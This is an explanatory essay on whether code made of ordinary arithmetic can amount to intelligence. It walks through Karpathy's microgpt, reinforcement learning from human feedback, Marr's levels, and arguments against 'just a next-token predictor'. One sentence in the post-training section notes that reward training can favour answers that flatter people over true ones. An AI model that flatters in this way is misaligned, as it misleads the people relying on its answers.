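# Whether ordinary mathematical algorithms can amount to intelligence, and what reading the code can show

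## The inference from dull code to no intelligence

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can carry out. Today's AI systems run on algorithms, and a schoolchild could do most of the steps, such as multiplying two numbers, adding the results, or keeping the larger of two values. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeating such steps an enormous number of times. The code for a small model can be short enough to read, as in microgpt, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains and runs a miniature language model. Some people who read such code conclude that nothing so plain could be intelligent.

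The reaction is older than language models. Weizenbaum (1966) described it in *ELIZA*, which presented a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords in the user's sentence and fitting the user's words into stock replies. Once such a program is explained plainly enough, he wrote, "it stands revealed as a mere collection of procedures, each quite comprehensible". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops regarding the program as intelligent, seeing it as a curiosity instead. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to respond to ELIZA this way, and they were probably right to, but the same inference becomes a problem when it is applied as a general rule.

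### The argument in steps

Written out, the general rule looks like this:

1. The system consists of ordinary mathematical operations.
2. Nothing in those operations looks like thought.
3. Therefore the system is not intelligent.

The first premise is open to a minor objection. In *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a question about their book on AI risk by pointing out that an AI is a physical machine whose operations mathematics describes. The second premise seems fair, since multiplication does not look like thought. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because neither premise connects how the operations look with what the whole system can do. The argument needs another premise, such as "a system is intelligent only if its individual operations look like thought". People who find the argument convincing rely on that premise,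 usually without stating it, and it is much less obvious than the two they do state. Philosophers call one version of this mistake the redescription fallacy, which is inferring that a system lacks a capacity merely because its operations have a lower-level description.

Weizenbaum's observer also had an advantage over someone who reads a neural network's code today, because he understood the entire program, including its rules and replies. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in If Anyone Builds It that nobody yet understands how a modern AI's complex behaviour arises from its simple parts. A reader could correctly say "I could have written that" about the multiplications, but not about the trained model, which no person wrote.

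### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says "the code is dull, so there's no intelligence here" might believe any of these:

- No algorithm can be intelligent.
- Dull code is evidence against intelligence.
- This particular program is not intelligent.
- The code of a superintelligent system, one that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would look different from the code of current models.

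The claim that no algorithm can be intelligent covers every possible program, so reading any number of dull ones cannot establish it. It needs an argument from principle, such as the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. An argument of that kind applies equally to intricate programs, so for anyone who accepts it, the dullness of the code is irrelevant.

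Whether dull code is evidence against intelligence is a question about probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the way to check:

odds of intelligence after looking = odds before × P(dull code | intelligent) / P(dull code | not intelligent)

Finding dull code should lower the odds that a system is intelligent only if intelligent systems have dull code less often than unintelligent ones do. Whether they do depends largely on what "dull" means. If it means that the program consists of a few kinds of elementary operation, every program on an ordinary computer qualifies, including any intelligent one there may be. Both kinds of system are then certain to have dull code, so finding it doesn't change the odds. If "dull" means "a short list of canned replies", intelligent systems may well have dull code far less often than unintelligent ones, and finding it would then greatly lower the odds.

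The claim that a particular program is not intelligent is far more modest, and inspecting the code can often support it. Anyone who reads ELIZA's rules can see how little they cover. But that conclusion depends on what those rules do, so it doesn't extend to a program with different rules, even if a computer executes both using the same set of machine instructions.

The claim about superintelligent code is a forecast about engineering, which people can accept or reject whatever they think of today's models. Someone who thinks highly of these models may accept it because they expect the next advance to need new methods, while someone who thinks them stupid may reject it because they expect the same few hundred lines to produce superintelligence with vastly more data and computing power.

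### What "the code" refers to

In a system that learns, the word "code" is itself slippery. Take a commuter who wants to predict how long a bus ride will last from the number of stops. She settles on a formula:

minutes = *a* × stops + *b*

This fixed pattern of operations is the architecture. The numbers *a* and *b* are the weights, which start out arbitrary. The training program is the human-readable code that adjusts them using a record of past rides. The learning objective is the quantity that the adjustments improve, here how close the predicted times are to the real ones.

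If both weights start at 1, the formula predicts 5 minutes for the first recorded ride, which had 4 stops and took 13 minutes. The prediction is 8 minutes short, so the training program raises *a* by 0.01 × 8 × 4 = 0.32 and *b* by 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. The prediction for that ride rises to 6.36. The record also contains a ride that had 10 stops and took 25 minutes. After many passes through both rides, the weights settle close to *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, meaning two minutes per stop plus five minutes of overhead.

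The training program and the finished predictor are both very dull algorithms. Nobody could find the "two minutes a stop" by reading the training program, because the same program might produce three minutes if it were run on another city's records. A language model has the same parts on a much larger scale. It can have many billions of weights, and its basic learning objective is to predict the next token accurately, where a token is a unit of text such as a character or part of a word. Someone can therefore read the model's whole training program and architecture, correctly report that they are simple, and still have seen nothing that the model learned.

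### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of how several descriptions of one machine can all be true, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

The most abstract level concerns what the machine computes and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect a bill to follow certain rules: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. According to Marr, these rules define addition. They hold whether the register uses gears or chips, and however it represents numbers.

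The next level is the procedure, which Marr calls the level of representation and algorithm. The register needs a way to write numbers and a method for combining them. It might use Arabic numerals, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds 9, or it might use binary, in which thirty-seven is 100101. Roman numerals (XXXVII) would also represent the number, but they make multiplication very awkward, so the choice of notation affects what the machine can do easily.

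The hardware is the lowest level. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also describes a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, that runs the standard unbeatable procedure for tic-tac-toe.

The levels are only loosely coupled. Several procedures can compute the same thing, and several kinds of hardware can run the same procedure, as the entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. Marr therefore advised explaining each phenomenon at the level where it belongs. The afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb is mostly explained by the eye's physical mechanisms. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that appears to flip between two orientations as one watches. Part of the explanation is presumably a network of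 neurons with two stable states, but a full explanation must also include the fact that the drawing has two equally plausible interpretations in three dimensions.

Saying that an AI system multiplies and adds describes its procedure in very small steps, while saying that it can solve many kinds of problem describes what the whole system achieves. Marr warned that one can almost never understand a complex system just by extrapolating from the properties of its elementary components. He gave the example of a bottle of gas, whose temperature and pressure physicists describe with separate laws rather than with an equation for each particle. They do try to show that these laws agree with the description of the particles.

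The levels are still coupled, even if loosely. A cash register with room for only four digits, two of them for cents, cannot display a bill of 250.00, and anyone can discover this by looking inside, without ringing up an item. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some philosophers of science go further and regard the levels as simplified views of a single mechanism, with no real independence from one another. On either view, examining the inside of a machine can rule out a capacity if it reveals a definite limit, but showing that the machine's operations are ordinary does not identify such a limit.

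For machine learning, the same entry puts the task or objective at the top level, the architecture and learning procedure in the middle, and the software and chips at the bottom. This works well for describing how a model learns, but the finished model needs a second analysis. In the bus example, the objective was to come close to the recorded times, while the finished predictor computes two minutes a stop plus five, a rule that appears nowhere in the commuter's code.

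### What "intelligence" means

People use the word "intelligence" in several ways. Here it means the capacity to solve a wide range of problems, including new ones. This is close to the definition that Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, distilled from ten definitions by psychologists: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The psychologists had mostly described an individual who can succeed or fail at something in an environment and has to learn because unexpected things happen there. Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out reasoning and planning, which they treat as means of achieving goals. They allow that a machine might succeed by other means that humans lack.

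They also turned the definition into a formula, which adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. The most common objection they heard was that a few equations obviously couldn't capture intelligence. None of the objectors managed to say what was wrong with the equations, although one of the two authors followed a critic out of the conference centre and down the street, begging for an explanation.

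If intelligence is a capacity in this sense, code matters only as a clue to performance. Legg and Hutter accept that even a lookup table, a program that only looks up a stored answer for each possible input, would count as intelligent if it performed well enough, and they "simply do not care" how inefficient it would be. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats their definition as one of the main options, but also presents a later one by Pei Wang, which defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The lookup table would presumably not meet Wang's definition, because it has every answer in advance and never adapts.

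Other authors require understanding as well as performance, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. We would naturally conclude that the student never understood arithmetic and had perhaps memorised the answers. The same reasoning applies to language models. A model with a given capacity would succeed at any task for which that capacity is enough, so failure at such a task should lower our confidence that the model has it. Understanding of this kind affects behaviour, and a broad enough test of performance would detect it. Searle asks for more, because the man in his room gives all the right answers and still understands nothing. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding makes no measurable difference to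 performance, it has no practical importance, and they are not sure how to define it. That reply will satisfy someone who wants to know what a machine can do, but not Searle, who was asking whether it understands.

Even in the capacity sense, intelligence may not be something we can rank on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define it much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but they argue against such a ranking. A single score requires someone to sort tasks into types and decide how much each type counts, and they see no non-arbitrary way to do this. Suppose an AI system scores 9 out of 10 at programming and 1 at household errands, while a person scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, the person leads, 5.5 to 5. If programming counts for 70 per cent, the AI system leads,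 6.6 to 5.3. Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments by simplicity, but a critic can fairly ask why simplicity should set the weights.

The argument has less force when one system beats another at every task, because that system then ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. "Superintelligence" therefore keeps a reasonably clear meaning, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is less likely than "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman abilities and failures that few humans would share. They conclude that one bizarre mistake does not rule out general intelligence, nor does a high IQ test score establish it. On this view, calling a system "not intelligent" is vague unless the goals and environments are specified.

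Chilson and Schwitzgebel also distinguish two ways in which an intelligence can be familiar. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Step 2 of the inference, that nothing in the operations looks like thought, amounts to the claim that the system is inwardly unfamiliar. This claim may well be correct, but it leaves open how many kinds of problem the system can solve.

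Consciousness is a separate matter, since it concerns whether a system has experiences, and a system might solve problems very well without having any. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models. They accept describing the models as having knowledge and beliefs under certain conditions, but urge much more caution about conscious experience.

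## What the code of a language model contains

Karpathy's *microgpt*, published on 12 February 2026, is a file containing everything needed to train and run a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT. It is about 200 lines of plain Python and uses no outside libraries. A comment at the top reads: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." The program trains on a list of first names and then generates new ones. The task is simple, but a commercial chatbot has the same main parts, and in *microgpt* each part is short enough to follow by hand.

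### Data and tokens

The program downloads 32,033 names, one per line (emma, olivia, ava and so on), and shuffles them. Each name counts as one document. For a commercial model, a document would be something like a web page.

A neural network works only with numbers, so the tokenizer assigns one to each letter, from 0 for *a* to 25 for *z*. The numbers are arbitrary labels, and Karpathy writes in his guide to the program that they might as well be emoji. A 27th token marks both the beginning and the end of a name. The name "emma" therefore provides five exercises in prediction. Starting from the opening marker, the model must predict *e*, *m*, *m*, *a* and then the closing marker. Commercial tokenizers use chunks of text instead of single letters and have about 100,000 tokens, so a common word like "the" takes up only one.

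### Automatic differentiation

The model has 4,192 weights, which start as small random numbers. To improve them, the program uses each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the model's errors would grow or shrink if that weight were raised slightly.

The program finds gradients by recording every calculation it performs. Its six basic operations are adding, multiplying, raising to a power, taking a logarithm, taking an exponential, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The file gives each operation a short rule for how the result changes when an input changes. For example, the product *a* × *b* changes *b* times as fast as *a* does.

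The chain rule from calculus then joins these rules together. If a car goes twice as fast as a bicycle and the bicycle goes four times as fast as a walker, the car goes eight times as fast as the walker. The program multiplies rates in the same way along each path from a weight to the final error, and adds up the paths if there are several. Karpathy gives this example:

*L* = *a* × *b* + *a*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3

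Here *L* is 8. Raising *a* affects *L* through the product, at a rate of 3, and directly, at a rate of 1, so the gradient for *a* is 4. The gradient for *b* is 2. If *a* goes up by 0.001, *L* goes up by about 0.004.

This is the hardest mathematics in the file. PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, does the same calculation on large arrays of numbers instead of one number at a time.

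### Attention

The architecture first looks up two lists of 16 numbers, one for the current letter and one for its position in the name. It adds the lists together and rescales the result to a standard size. The numbers in both lists are weights, so they mean nothing until training adjusts them.

Next comes attention, the only step at which the program uses anything about earlier letters. It multiplies the current list by three separate grids of weights to get three new lists, which have the names query, key and value. It then compares the query of the current letter with the key of every letter so far, including the current one, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values:

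weight on position *t* = exp(*q* · *k*ₜ / √*d*) / Σₛ exp(*q* · *k*ₛ / √*d*)

output = Σₜ (weight on position *t*) × *v*ₜ

Here *q* is the query, *k*ₜ and *v*ₜ are the key and value at position *t*, and the dot means to multiply matching entries and add the products. The sums run over all positions so far. The lists being compared have length *d*. In microgpt, *d* is 4 because the program splits each list of 16 numbers into four parts and compares each part separately. These four comparisons are the attention heads.

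Suppose the model has received "emm" and has to predict the next letter. One head has the query (2, 0, 1, 0) for the second *m*. With some invented keys, the calculation goes like this:

| Position | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| *e* | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.71 |
| First *m* | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
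| Second *m* | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The exponentials add up to 10.39, and dividing each by that total gives the weights in the last column, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. If the first number in the value list is 5 for *e*, 1 for the marker and 0 for both *m*s, the first number in the output is 0.71 × 5 + 0.10 × 1 = 3.65, and most of it comes from the *e*.

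Karpathy uses the same name to suggest what a head might learn. Training could produce a query that matches the keys of recent vowels, which would help predict what follows the second *m*. But the program contains no mention of vowels. If a head learns to pick them out, it does so through its weights, and someone who read only the formulas above couldn't know it. The word "attention" is no guide either, because it suggests a mental activity, while the code computes a weighted average.

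The program then joins the outputs of the four heads, multiplies them by another grid of weights, and adds the result to the list it had before the attention step.

### The feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer handles each position on its own. It expands the 16 numbers to 64 by multiplying them by a grid of weights, applies ReLU, and shrinks them back to 16 with a second grid:

output = *W*₂ × ReLU(*W*₁ × *x*)

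The layer would be almost pointless without ReLU, because multiplying by two grids in a row is the same as multiplying by a single grid, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which switches parts of the layer off for some inputs and leaves them on for others. Karpathy writes that the model does most of its "thinking" (his quotation marks) in this layer.

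The program adds the result to the earlier list, as it did after attention, and a last grid turns the 16 numbers into 27 scores, one for each possible next token. Exponentials turn the scores into probabilities, as they did to produce the attention weights. The complete architecture has 4,192 weights: 432 for the letters, 256 for the positions, 1,024 for attention, 2,048 for the feed-forward layer and 432 for the final scores.

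### The loss and the optimizer

The learning objective is to give a high probability to whatever token really comes next. The program measures its failure to do so with a quantity known as the loss:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(correct next token)

where *n* is the number of predictions in the name and ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. No model could achieve that on names, since "ann" may be complete or may go on to become "anna".

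An untrained model guesses roughly evenly among the 27 tokens, giving each a probability of about 1/27, so its loss is about ln 27, or 3.3. Karpathy reports a loss of around 2.37 after 1,000 training steps. Since e^2.37 is about 10.7, this is the loss expected from guessing evenly among about 11 tokens. The typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) has risen from about 3.7 per cent to 9.3 per cent.

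The exact figure isn't very reliable, because the program prints the loss for one name at a time and some names are harder than others. In Karpathy's run it rose from 3.37 to 3.42 between the first step and the second. The general fall is more informative, because a thousand steps use only a thousand names, about 3 per cent of the list, and the program calculates the loss on each name before learning from it. Unless the list contains a lot of duplicates, the model can't have lowered its loss by memorising names, so it must have learned patterns from some names that also apply to others. Karpathy mentions a few likely ones: names often start with a consonant, they rarely have three consonants in a row, and *q* tends to come with *u*.

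The program lowers the loss by moving each weight a little in the direction that its gradient indicates. In its simplest form, one step is:

new weight = old weight − *η* × (∂loss / ∂weight)

The symbol *η* (eta) stands for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and the fraction is the gradient. In the earlier example, *L* was 8 and the gradients for *a* and *b* were 4 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, *a* becomes 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.96 and *b* becomes 3 − 0.01 × 2 = 2.98. Recalculating *L* gives 1.96 × 2.98 + 1.96, or about 7.80. The commuter adjusted her bus formula in the same way, with half the squared error as the loss.

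microgpt uses a refinement of this step, the Adam optimizer. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. After correcting both averages for having started at zero, it makes this change:

new weight = old weight − *η* × *m* / (√*v* + 0.00000001)

Dividing by √*v* keeps weights with steep gradients from moving much further than the others. On the first step, *m* is the gradient and √*v* is its size, so nearly every weight moves up or down by about 0.01. The learning rate then shrinks steadily towards zero. All 1,000 steps take about a minute on Karpathy's laptop.

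### Sampling

After training, the program no longer changes the weights and uses them to generate names. It feeds in the start marker, gets 27 probabilities, draws a token at random according to them, and feeds that token back in. It repeats this until it draws the marker again or reaches the limit of 16 tokens. The names from Karpathy's run include kamon, vialan, karia, anna and anton.

Another number, the temperature, controls how often the program draws unlikely letters. A comment in the file says that it controls the "creativity" of the text. The program does this by dividing the scores by the temperature before working out the probabilities. At microgpt's setting of 0.5, this has the same effect as squaring every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the program draws likely letters more often and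 unlikely ones less often.

### From microgpt to a commercial model

Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens, using thousands of specialised chips for months. Their networks use far longer lists, often more than a hundred layers where microgpt has one, and newer variants of several components. Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, says that none of these changes alters the core algorithm. He has also published a fuller system, which Willison, in *nanochat*, describes as a ChatGPT-style program that covers training, running the model and a web interface in about 8,000 lines. It costs about 100 dollars in rented computing to train a version that can hold a conversation, though not always coherently.

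Outsiders can't inspect the code of the strongest closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish it. They rely on technical reports and open models instead. An "open-weight" release often includes only the architecture and the trained weights, without the training program or the data. So a person who calls the code of a leading chatbot dull is usually inferring this from similar open models. The inference is reasonable, but a company could have made substantial changes without disclosing them.

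### Post-training

So far the model has only learned to continue documents, in a stage that developers call pre-training. At this stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of them. It needs post-training to become a useful assistant.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers replace the web pages with well-written conversations and continue training. Karpathy points out that the algorithm stays the same, because the model is still learning to predict the next token.

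Reinforcement learning changes more than the text. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With human feedback, the scores derive from people's preferences. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They can't read millions of answers, so developers commonly train a second network, a reward model, to predict their choices. A standard formula for this is:

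probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

where *r*A and *r*B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers. If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until such predictions fit the choices that people made. Its scores can then stand in for a human judge.

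For some tasks, no human judge is necessary. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run the model's code to see if it works. Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only one is right. The right answer scores 1, the others score 0, and the average is 0.25. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning adjusts the weights like this for each answer:

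new weight = old weight + *η* × (score − average score) × (∂ ln *p*(answer) / ∂weight)

The score minus the average is 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one, so the step makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If the bracket with the scores always equalled 1 and the answer were a passage from a web page, this would be the ordinary pre-training step, apart from averaging over the tokens. So Karpathy can say that the model is still training on documents, which are now made of its own tokens.

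The description is mechanically accurate, but it obscures a change in the learning objective. In pre-training, the model learns to match existing text, while in reinforcement learning it learns to get a higher score, and may do so with a solution that appears nowhere in its training data. "Trained only to predict the next token" was accurate for early GPT models and still fits microgpt. For today's chatbots, it confuses how the model produces text, which is still one token at a time, with what training rewarded. Karpathy's remark that a model only knows which sequences are statistically plausible given its training data fits a pre-trained model better than one that has also had its answers checked. A high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, because people may prefer one that flatters them.

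Models that share the same formulas can differ greatly in performance. The French company Mistral opened a public preview of its Mistral Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and released the weights of an improved version later that month. Mistral says it gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning in between. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. Mistral measured the first figure itself and didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, so the 13-point rise is only a rough measure of that effect. But the two versions presumably share an architecture, in which case someone who compared their formulas would find nothing to explain the improvement.

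### How the program compares with the weights

microgpt contains roughly 8,000 characters, not counting indentation. A character takes up 8 bits, so the program is about 64,000 bits long. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights. Developers usually train with 16 bits or so per weight, but even after compression to 4 bits each, the weights dwarf the program:

| Item | Arithmetic | Bits |
|---|---|---|
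| microgpt, program | 8,000 characters × 8 | 64,000 |
| microgpt, weights | 4,192 weights × 64 | about 268,000 |
| nanochat, program | 8,000 lines × 40 characters × 8 | about 2.6 million |
| Mistral Large 4, weights | 1 trillion weights × 4 | 4 trillion |

The Mistral weights are about 60 million times as long as microgpt. Mistral's own training code is certainly longer than microgpt, so nanochat is probably a fairer comparison. The weights are about 1.6 million times as long as nanochat, assuming 40 characters a line, as in microgpt, and leaving out PyTorch, which nanochat relies on. If Mistral's program were a hundred times as long as nanochat, the weights would still be more than 15,000 times as long as the program.

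The real file is somewhat bigger than this arithmetic suggests, probably because some of the numbers need more than 4 bits. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives the size of the 4-bit version as about 610 gigabytes, or 4.9 trillion bits. The model uses only some of its weights at each step. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the network contains 128 specialised sub-networks, and each step uses four of them plus a shared one. That article puts the number of active weights at about 52 billion, while Mistral's original announcement puts it at 49 billion. Either figure is roughly a twentieth of the total.

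The number of bits used to store a model's weights can overstate how much the model knows, because many of those bits may be redundant. In microgpt, for example, the random number generator always starts from the same point, so anyone who runs the program again on the same list of names, with the same version of Python, should get the same 4,192 weights. The 64,000 bits of program and the list of names therefore determine all 268,000 bits of weights, and whatever the weights contain beyond the program came from the names.

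Karpathy suggests replacing the names in the training data with city names, English words or short poems. The model will then learn to produce those, and the rest of the code can stay as it is. The code shows how training finds the weights, but not what they encode. Karpathy lets the reader decide whether the model understands anything, but adds that the mechanism is "fully contained in the 200 lines above". Those lines do contain the procedure for finding and applying the weights, but not the pattern of putting *u* after *q*, which the model can learn only from the names.

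## Whether "only mathematics" implies "not intelligent"

A reader who has worked through microgpt can truthfully say that a language model does nothing but arithmetic. Such remarks are so common that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, invented a religion called Justaism for the people who make them. Its followers believe that GPT is just a next-token predictor, a function approximator, a gigantic autocomplete or a stochastic parrot, and that AI taking over from humanity is therefore just a fantasy. When one of them wrote on his blog that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, Aaronson replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation.

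The commenter could accept that reply. As Aaronson points out, whether AI will match people at every task is an empirical question, and whether it would then truly think is a philosophical one. Someone can consistently answer yes to one and no to the other. If intelligence is the capacity to solve a wide range of problems, the word "just" matters only when it refers to some problem the system can't solve.

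### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, coined the term "redescription fallacy" for arguments that skip this step. They had in mind critics who say that language models couldn't possibly be good models of some mental capacity because they merely perform statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. Striking C, E and G together produces a pleasant chord, while striking C, C sharp and D produces a harsh one. "Hammers striking strings" describes both chords, but it leaves out which strings sound together, and harmony depends on that.

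Calling a language model arithmetic leaves out the weights in the same way. Microgpt is arithmetic both before training, when it outputs jumbled letters, and afterwards, when it outputs text that looks like names. Millière and Buckner list six kinds of evidence about language models: the architecture, the learning objective, the number of weights, the training data, the model's behaviour, and what experiments reveal about its internal computations. They argue that the first four are often not enough to settle what a model can do. People who say "only mathematics" are usually relying on the architecture alone.

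An argument from a dull description can still be valid. Millière and Buckner's condition is that the critic must also have evidence that a system of the kind described is inherently incapable of the thing in question. The remark that AI is "just linear algebra" happens to be a good place to see how this would work. Suppose a machine could only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers and add the results, and someone wanted it to control a hallway light with two switches. The light should be on (1) when exactly one switch is up, and off (0) otherwise. If *x* and *y* are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, the machine computes:

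light = *a* × *x* + *b* × *y* + *c*

With both switches down the light must be 0, so *c* is 0. With only the first switch up it must be 1, so *a* is 1, and *b* is 1 for the same reason. But then the machine gives 2 when both switches are up, and the correct answer is 0, so no choice of weights gets all four cases right. Here a deflationary description does show that the machine lacks an ability, because the algebra supplies the missing premise.

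The proof doesn't carry over to language models, because they also use steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

light = ReLU(*x* + *y*) − 2 × ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1)

This gives 0 when both switches are down, 1 when exactly one is up, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are up. So these networks are not "just linear algebra", and one unremarkable extra operation is enough to remove the limit. Someone who argues that a language model can't do something because of its arithmetic needs a proof like the one about the light, but for the operations the model actually has.

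### The comparison with brains

Yudkowsky and Soares have a shorter answer on If Anyone Builds It. To say that AIs are "just math", they write, is like saying that humans are "just biochemistry". Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. If a complete description in ordinary physical or mathematical terms showed that a system wasn't intelligent, people wouldn't be intelligent either, because chemistry provides such a description of their brains.
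2. People are intelligent.
3. Therefore a description of this kind doesn't show that a system isn't intelligent.

A dualist, who believes that the mind is partly non-physical, can reject step 1, but for everyone else the argument seems to work. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, human brains run on mere chemistry, yet humans landed on the Moon.

They also call the mistake a fallacy of composition, the assumption that a whole must resemble its parts. A computer stores a photograph as 1s and 0s, but the photograph can show flowers in sunlight. A brain runs partly on norepinephrine, but a person can think about things other than chemistry. Likewise, multiplications can represent things that have nothing to do with multiplication.

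People who think a mind requires living tissue or a body can accept all three steps and still deny that any computer is intelligent. Their objection is then that computers lack such tissue or a body, and it doesn't depend on computers doing arithmetic.

The comparison with brains is much weaker as an argument *for* machine intelligence. A puddle is also made of molecules, and having that in common with brains doesn't make it intelligent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* has a joke about a reader who finds only ink on the novel's pages and posts a furious review. The essay uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word "deepity", a statement that is trivially true on one reading and sounds profound but is false on another. "AI is just linear algebra" fits this well enough. But a telephone directory is also ink on paper, so knowing that a book is made of ink and paper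 is no basis for either praising or dismissing it.

Evidence that people are intelligent comes mostly from what they say and do. Grzankowski and colleagues think the same sort of evidence should count for machines. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who remarked that someone could infer that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind without ever having seen him. Harnad thought that if a machine could be such a pen-pal, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just for being a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore start by attributing some mental states to language models and ask whether anything defeats the attribution. That goes well beyond parity with brains, because it assumes that fluent conversation indicates roughly the same thing in a machine as in a person. One reason to doubt this assumption is that the models learned from an enormous quantity of human conversation.

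### "Just a next-token predictor"

Many critics care less about the arithmetic than about what training rewarded. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan gives a careful version of this view in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024). He points out that knowing which word is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. We use "know" and "believe" for people, who can look at the world, find that they were wrong and change their minds. A bare model, which only turns a text into probabilities for the next token, cannot check anything against the world. Shanahan allows that these words might fit better if the model were part of a larger system with senses and the ability to act.

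Shanahan objects to the vocabulary used to describe the models, but he doesn't infer from any of this that they can't solve problems. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes him as calling next-token prediction an engineering fact about what a model does, and adding that it is "sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems". If intelligence is defined as a capacity, he concedes most of what a defender of the models would want.

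The cruder version is that an objective as simple as predicting the next token couldn't produce anything as complicated as thought. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that by the same reasoning humans would be "just next-child producers", because natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants. Yet natural selection produced animals that can do algebra, so a simple measure of success can produce a complicated system.

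Natural selection produced bacteria as well as humans, so a similar process need not produce intelligence. Hussain and colleagues mention differences between natural selection and language model training that may matter, such as competition for resources and an ancestral environment that was possibly richer than text from the internet. But they also describe how prediction could lead to something like thought. People had reasons for writing what they wrote, so a model that represented those reasons could predict the text better. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly regard "next-token prediction on broad data" as a very general name for many tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is a task in arithmetic, and predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a task in logic. A model could have memorised both answers, but memory alone won't give the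 answer to a long sum that nobody has written down before.

When the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that chatbots also go through post-training, commenters objected that this was just another layer on top of a machine that still basically ran on next-token prediction. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander answers that they were confusing levels.

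Alexander distinguishes three levels in people. Evolution shaped the genome, the genome builds a brain that learns from experience, and that learning produces particular ways of thinking, such as carrying the one in a sum. According to a theory known as predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensation and adjusting itself when the prediction is wrong. In AI, a company takes the place of evolution, next-token training takes the place of predicting sensations, and the result is whatever procedures the trained model uses. A woman adding up a bill is thinking about the sum, not about having children or her next sensation, although evolution built her brain. Alexander thinks that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" mistake how it learned for how it works out an answer.

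This seems logically right to me, but the parallel is less well supported than the distinction.

Predictive coding is an influential but unproven theory of the brain. If it is wrong, the description "next-sensation predictors" would no longer apply to people, but the example of evolution would still show that how a system came about is different from how it works. Alexander also writes that the inside of a model probably looks like a world-model, meaning an internal picture of how things behave. An analogy cannot establish this, because it is a claim about particular networks and has to be checked by looking inside them.

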